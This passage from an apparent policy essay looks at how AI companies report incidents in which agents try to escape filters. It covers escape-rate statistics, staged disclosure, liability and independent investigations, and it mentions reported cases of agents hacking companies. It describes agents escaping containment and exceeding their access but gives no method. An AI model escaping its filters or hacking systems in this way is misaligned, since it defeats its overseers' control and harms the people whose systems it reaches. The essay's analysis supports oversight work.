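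A reader of the informative version can work out that the agent made an attempt about once in 2,100 opportunities and got past the original filter once in 25,000. At that rate, 10 million similar runs a year would have produced about 400 escapes past the filter. Because this estimate is based on a single escape, the true figure could plausibly be from about 10 to 2,200.

The reader can also judge the repair. At the old rate, the company should have expected between two and three attempts in the 5,000 new runs. It saw two, so the agent seems as likely to try as before. Two blocked attempts are weak evidence that the new filter is better, particularly since the old one also stopped most attempts. The ten earlier attempts that used the same method amount to little more than one test.

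Most people will read only the first few sentences of an announcement, or a headline based on them, so the informative version begins with both the filter's success and its failure. Before the company publishes its new runs, researchers could test the three versions by showing each to a different group and asking everyone how many attempts they expect in those runs. The best version would be the one whose readers' estimates were closest to the actual number on average over many incidents, regardless of how much it worried them.

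### Could so much detail do harm?

A detailed account may teach attackers or other agents how to repeat the escape. Gomez and colleagues judged a similar risk to be low for their own paper, which describes gaps in reporting rules, because the rules are already public. That reason doesn't apply to a flaw in a company's software. But readers can judge the risk without the exact commands, the name of the flawed program or the address of the server, which an imitator would need. The company can publish the counts at once and hold back the technical details until everyone who uses the software has fixed it.

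Lawsuits are harder to deal with. The sentence "it failed only because it mistyped the address" would greatly help a customer suing the company, and Hoefer notes that regulators and prosecutors could use such an admission too. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that the law could shield developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Such a shield works best for confidential reports to a government. For public statements, lawyers will still prefer the reassuring version unless the law specifies what an announcement must contain.

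A company that reports incidents openly is also at a disadvantage against a competitor that never searched its logs. A common reporting format would help, because readers would notice if a company left "number of runs examined" blank. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further and recommends making reports of near misses compulsory, including those that occur in training, testing and internal use, and specifying which records a developer must keep.

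Companies often say they need to finish investigating before they can say anything reliable. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. With staged disclosure, a company doesn't have to choose between speed and accuracy. Within a few days, it would publish what the agent did, which systems it reached, whether it had stopped, and the date of the next update. Some weeks later, it would publish the number of runs, the barriers that failed and the results of the repair.

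People may remember the first account of an incident and miss the correction. Provisional INES ratings carry this risk, as did OpenAI's and Anthropic's early explanations of their models' behaviour. A first notice can reduce the risk by listing the open questions near the top and leaving out any explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

An independent investigator could then take over the questions that the company has most reason to answer in its own favor, such as whether luck or design stopped the agent. GovAI recommends requiring such investigations for sufficiently serious near misses as well as for incidents. Neither California nor the EU would have required one after the Hugging Face attack. California officials said that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the EU's rules don't call for outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal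 from their voluntary investigation, but OpenAI set the period it covered. If investigators chose the period, they could also look for earlier attempts that had failed unnoticed.
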